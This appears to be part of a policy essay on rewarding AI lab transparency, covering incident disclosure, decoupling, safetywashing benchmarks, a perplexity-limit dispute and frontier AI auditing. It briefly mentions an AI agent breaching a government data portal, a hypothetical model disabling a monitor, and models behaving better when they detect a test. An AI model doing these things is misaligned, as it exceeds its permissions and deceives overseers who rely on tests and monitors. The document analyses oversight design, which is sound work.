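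Officials have also criticised labs for disclosing too late. Australia's government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its data portals in June, and the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Philadelphia police objected to a two-month delay in a smaller case involving Anthropic.

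Even if the authorities punish only conduct, a lab that discloses an incident makes its own punishment more likely. Suppose the penalty for an incident is 10, and the penalty for hiding it is another 5. A lab that hides the incident faces a penalty of 15 if someone finds out and nothing otherwise, while a lab that discloses it faces a penalty of 10. Hiding it therefore brings a lower average penalty if the chance of discovery is below two thirds. Public credit worth 2 for disclosing would lower that threshold to about 53%. If the authorities instead halved the incident penalty for labs that reported promptly, the threshold would fall to a third. In this example, modest praise encourages disclosure less than leniency does, though too much leniency would make labs less careful about preventing incidents.

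Recognition is most useful for findings that outsiders would probably never have discovered, such as Google's training error and a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. For 11 months, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse had not run on about 133 million exchanges between Claude and the contractors who give feedback on it. A later review flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considered the lapse the most serious matter in the report, but most of the press led with something else.

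Anthropic says in its framework that its risk reports will cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and this earlier promise may have helped bring out bad news in this case. The company seems to have received little praise or blame for disclosing it.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practice earns a reward. He advises recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls such effects "very strong" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. He has an obvious interest in believing this and gives no figures. A practice that attracts recruits is also easier for a rival to copy than an admission of failure.

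Comparing labs by their number of published incidents will discourage them from publishing. OpenAI's 19 cases may mean that its agents misbehave more than other labs' agents, that it looks harder for misbehaviour, or that it publishes more of what it finds. A lab with no published cases may not have looked. A fairer comparison would also account for how much of its models' activity each lab had searched, how soon it told the people affected, and whether it had promised beforehand to publish what it found.

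## Box-ticking, and designs that make it harder

A lab that has published no incidents may have a written procedure for finding them and a manager in charge of it, yet do little to look for them. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a visible practice without changing its everyday work.

### How a practice separates from the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why decoupling doesn't require dishonest managers. People come to expect any serious organisation to have certain structures. An organisation that adopts them looks legitimate, which helps it attract resources and survive, whether or not the structures help it do its job. If they get in the way, managers keep the structures but separate them from the actual work. Close inspection would expose the gap, so people rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence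 and good faith".

*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies. It found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a company responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended. A penalty may deter a lab that is faking, but a lab whose safety and product teams rarely talk to each other probably needs practical help more.

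A company can also carry out a practice faithfully and still achieve nothing. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the usual definition of decoupling, a gap between policy and practice, was too narrow. Researchers now use the term means–ends decoupling for a gap between a practice and its purpose. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for research on what companies' social and environmental activities achieve, not just whether companies carry them out. For example, a lab might run every test in its safety framework on schedule, even though the tests are too easy to reveal a danger. An inspector who checked only that the tests took place would find the lab fully compliant.

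### Safety scores that rise with ability

Some AI safety benchmarks have this weakness. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If so, a lab can present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They weighted the test results so that the combined score varied as much as possible between models, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and they treated anything below 40% as low.

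Scores on two common tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Both alignment scores correlated about as closely with the amount of computing power used in training as with capability, so a lab could probably climb either ranking by training a bigger model.

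The scores still mean something, since a more capable model may really misunderstand fewer instructions. But a lab shouldn't get separate credit for safety gains that its model's ability would predict. Suppose that among existing models, each extra 10 points of ability comes with 5 extra points of safety. A new model that gains 20 points of ability would then be expected to gain 10 of safety. If it gains 12, a scorecard could reward the extra 2.

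Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly scores on every new safety benchmark correlate with capability, because they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be distinct from capability. But a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good. The models they tested also date from 2024 or earlier, and tests of whether people like a model's answers are very different from tests of whether it can help make a weapon.

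### What a management certificate covers

A company can also seek a certificate for how it manages AI. The best known is ISO 42001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside firm checks that the company meets these requirements and issues a certificate, which usually lasts three years, with a shorter inspection every year. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified.

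Inspectors look for evidence that the company follows its own procedures, so a policy that exists only on paper should fail. But the company decides which of its activities the certificate covers, and the standard sets no level of danger at which a model must not be released. A lab could meet the standard with a careful, well-documented process for approving risky models. The certificate is evidence that somebody is managing the risks, which is useful to know about a small supplier but much less informative about a frontier lab.

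### The dispute over perplexity

A lab that promises not to build models beyond a certain level could earn credit for restraint, but only if outsiders can measure that level. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in late 2026 about how to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued for basing shared safety standards partly on a measure called perplexity. Labs would agree on common limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

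Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge collection of documents. If the model gives every correct next word a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, and if it gives each a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. More generally, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to each correct word, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better for both.

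Pachocki reasons that methods of building AI mostly draw on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text, so progress in prediction is central to progress in AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR supported his proposal, calling perplexity a natural metric to build limits around, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). One of her colleagues, speaking personally, thought limiting perplexity was much better than limiting computing power alone, because labs keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing power. Using OpenAI's figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years.

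In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the data but saw three drawbacks in limits based on loss. The main one is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an Anthropic version of a public index.

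| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also argued that a lab could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A lab could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, though it could still do almost anything.

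Another version would be harder to spot. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Training it to give one correct word in every hundred a probability of one in a million raises its perplexity to about 2.28, although it predicts the other 99 words as well as before.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that labs would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage. Teachers paid for test scores might similarly drop whatever the tests don't cover. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

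Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare across labs, and he wanted to combine it with other measurements. Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose that. The risk of gaming is harder to judge because no limit exists yet, so no lab has had a reason to make its loss look worse.

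Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party enforces it. They point out that a number is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. Auditors could read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to bring out any ability the lab had hidden. Some cases would remain unclear, because a lab might have good reasons to change how it splits text into tokens, which would also change its score. Kaplan also wants auditors inside the labs to check the finished model's abilities, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

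The exchange was also a small test of recognition. Publishing the figures gave OpenAI's competitors a clearer view of its progress, as Pachocki admitted, and several researchers praised the company for publishing them anyway. On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own. Kaplan did so four days later, "responding in kind", though he also wanted to rebut the proposal. Each lab measured loss on its own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Even so, within two weeks of a rival's disclosure, Anthropic released information that labs rarely share and that no law required it to publish.

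### Checking the whole company

Both sides of that dispute would rely on independent checking, which Illinois will require from 2028. But auditors can also fall into box-ticking. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal led by the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), warns that they can easily end up examining what is most visible instead of what is most dangerous.

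An auditor might approve a lab's public model while employees use a riskier version with broader permissions. The lab might relax a filter after the audit. Or the public service might be well defended while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server. In each case, the auditor's findings would be accurate, but the public would still underestimate the risk. The proposal therefore asks auditors to assess the whole company, including its unreleased models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This takes longer, exposes more of the lab's secrets and requires scarce experts.

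Audits differ greatly in depth, so *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four assurance levels.

| Level | Duration | What auditors get | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off, and some internal information | Achievable |
| 2. Moderate | At least months | Unredacted safety arguments, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Expected by mid-2026 |
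| 3. High | Several years | Full access to the models and authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Not yet feasible |

It recommends the first level for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs. At the second level, auditors would rerun some of the lab's own tests to check that the lab had run them as described. That would verify much of what readers of a system card have to take on trust.

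A level indicates how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could establish with high assurance that a lab's safeguards are terrible. A badge would therefore have to show the verdict as well as the level, because people could mistake "level 2" alone for a safety rating.

The levels feasible now are also better for finding mistakes than for finding fraud. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model may likewise behave better when it detects a test, even if the company did not design it to.

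### Random checks

Labs can't prepare for surprise checks, and auditors who check only a sample can inspect each case more thoroughly. In the earlier example of a badge worth 10 to a lab, honest compliance was better for the lab than box-ticking if checks caught more than a third of box-ticking. If a thorough audit catches 80% of box-ticking in the cases it covers, auditors need to inspect only about 42% of cases to reach that threshold.

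Journals could audit articles at random, but there are too few frontier labs to sample labs the same way. Auditors could instead check a random sample of claims from each lab's system card after publication. Suppose a card makes 200 checkable claims, 20 of them false. Auditors who pick 10 at random have about a 66% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one claim is false, their chance falls to 5%. Random checks would therefore often expose general carelessness but usually miss a single crucial falsehood. Auditors would do better to check the most important claims every time and sample the rest.

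The lab would have to agree to this in advance and keep its test records ready, since auditors can't make a surprise visit to a company that may refuse them entry.

### Expiry and revocation

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because labs keep changing their models, filters and tools. It proposes that auditors publish the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply. A three-year certificate looks long by comparison, since a lab matching Anthropic's pace in the second half of 2026 would release more than a dozen generations of models in that time.

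The simplest rule would tie a badge to one version of a model. At the journal Biostatistics, badges stayed on articles after the data had disappeared, and such a rule would have prevented this only if someone had also kept checking the same version. A lab can also weaken the safeguards around a model without changing the model, and outsiders may not notice. Continuous monitoring could catch this but would cost much more.

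Revocation is harder than expiry because someone has to accuse the lab of something. A small rater may fear a lawsuit or losing the lab's cooperation. Automatic expiry avoids the confrontation because the lab has to submit new evidence to renew, but every renewal takes time for both sides.

### Raters that the rated don't pay

A company that pays for its own audit can switch auditors if it dislikes the result. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors then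 reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

That last result matters because conduct changed along with the reports. But the experiment combined several reforms, so we can't tell how much the payment alone contributed. A regulator that could punish factories was also reading the reports, so truthful ratings of AI labs might achieve less if embarrassment were the only consequence.

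AVERI accepts no cash from frontier developers but does accept free use of their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Refusing cash doesn't make an auditor fully independent, because it may still depend on the labs' cooperation, as METR does, and its donors may have their own views about AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests further protections, including standard contracts that stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor and a waiting period before people move between labs and auditing firms. Because so few people are qualified, a long waiting period would leave some audits without staff.

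It also calls for a body to audit the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. The United States has a board of this kind for the firms that audit listed companies. An AI version would need government backing, so a voluntary scheme couldn't create one by itself.

### Credit for unfavourable results

A badge that goes only to labs with good results rewards them for choosing easy tests. Raters can avoid this by giving the same badge to any lab that follows a test plan approved in advance and publishes the results, good or bad.

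Giving labs extra recognition for reporting bad news would be a mistake, because they could earn it with trivial confessions. A company might publish 30 cases of a model being rude and omit the one in which the model disabled a monitor. Even if labs received the same recognition whatever they reported, one could display a badge for candour next to a model that had just failed its safety tests, so the badge would have to make clear that it was awarded for disclosure.

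Auditors should also report problems that the lab has since fixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects companies to have a chance to correct problems before the report is published. Those corrections make the company safer, which is the purpose, but if the report leaves out the original problems, readers can't tell a careful lab from one that repaired 20 faults in the final week.

### Turning a badge into a requirement

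Once nearly everyone has a badge, a little more praise is unlikely to persuade the rest. The journal *Psychological Science* responded by making openness the default. No rater can impose such a default on AI labs, but large customers could. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that governments should require audits when they buy AI systems, particularly for health and defence, and identifies insurers as another source of pressure.

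Requirements also have drawbacks. If labs expect a voluntary practice to become compulsory, some will refuse to adopt it. Lawmakers may also settle on the weakest version that most companies already follow. And a metric written into law is hard to update. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Faisal reports, based on Anthropic's disclosures, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If those figures include all the computing that the law counts, some of the year's most capable models fall below its threshold without anyone trying to evade it.

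A sensible compromise would be to make the basic document compulsory and keep recognition for practices that are still rare, such as letting auditors rerun tests. Raters would have to keep raising the standard, though, and companies that had just met the old one would complain about the change, with some justification.

### When box-ticking still helps

Empty compliance can have useful side effects. A lab that writes a safety framework for appearances still creates a record that others can cite when it falls short. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of omitting risk tiers from its model cards only because OpenAI had promised to include them. An imperfect rule also gives people something to improve. In arguing for a limit on perplexity, Larsen and colleagues say they think people would probably notice the worst gaming and could then amend the standard.

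Compliance also needs staff to write the framework, answer the rater's survey and chase other teams for test results. These employees may come to believe in the work, as officials did at aid agencies rated by the transparency index, and may warn colleagues about a danger nobody had assigned them to find. If decoupling often starts through confusion rather than intent, a persistent employee with a checklist could bring a lab's practice somewhat closer to its stated policy.

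Meyer and Rowan's account suggests a worse outcome, in which the company hires compliance staff because it looks good and keeps them away from decisions. Compliance work may even take time away from testing. If the public or lawmakers mistake the paperwork for safety, they may stop asking for anything better.

A lab's records can partly show whether its safety team has any influence. A rater could ask how often the team objected to a release in the past year, how often executives overruled it, and whether it could see the launch schedule early enough to object.
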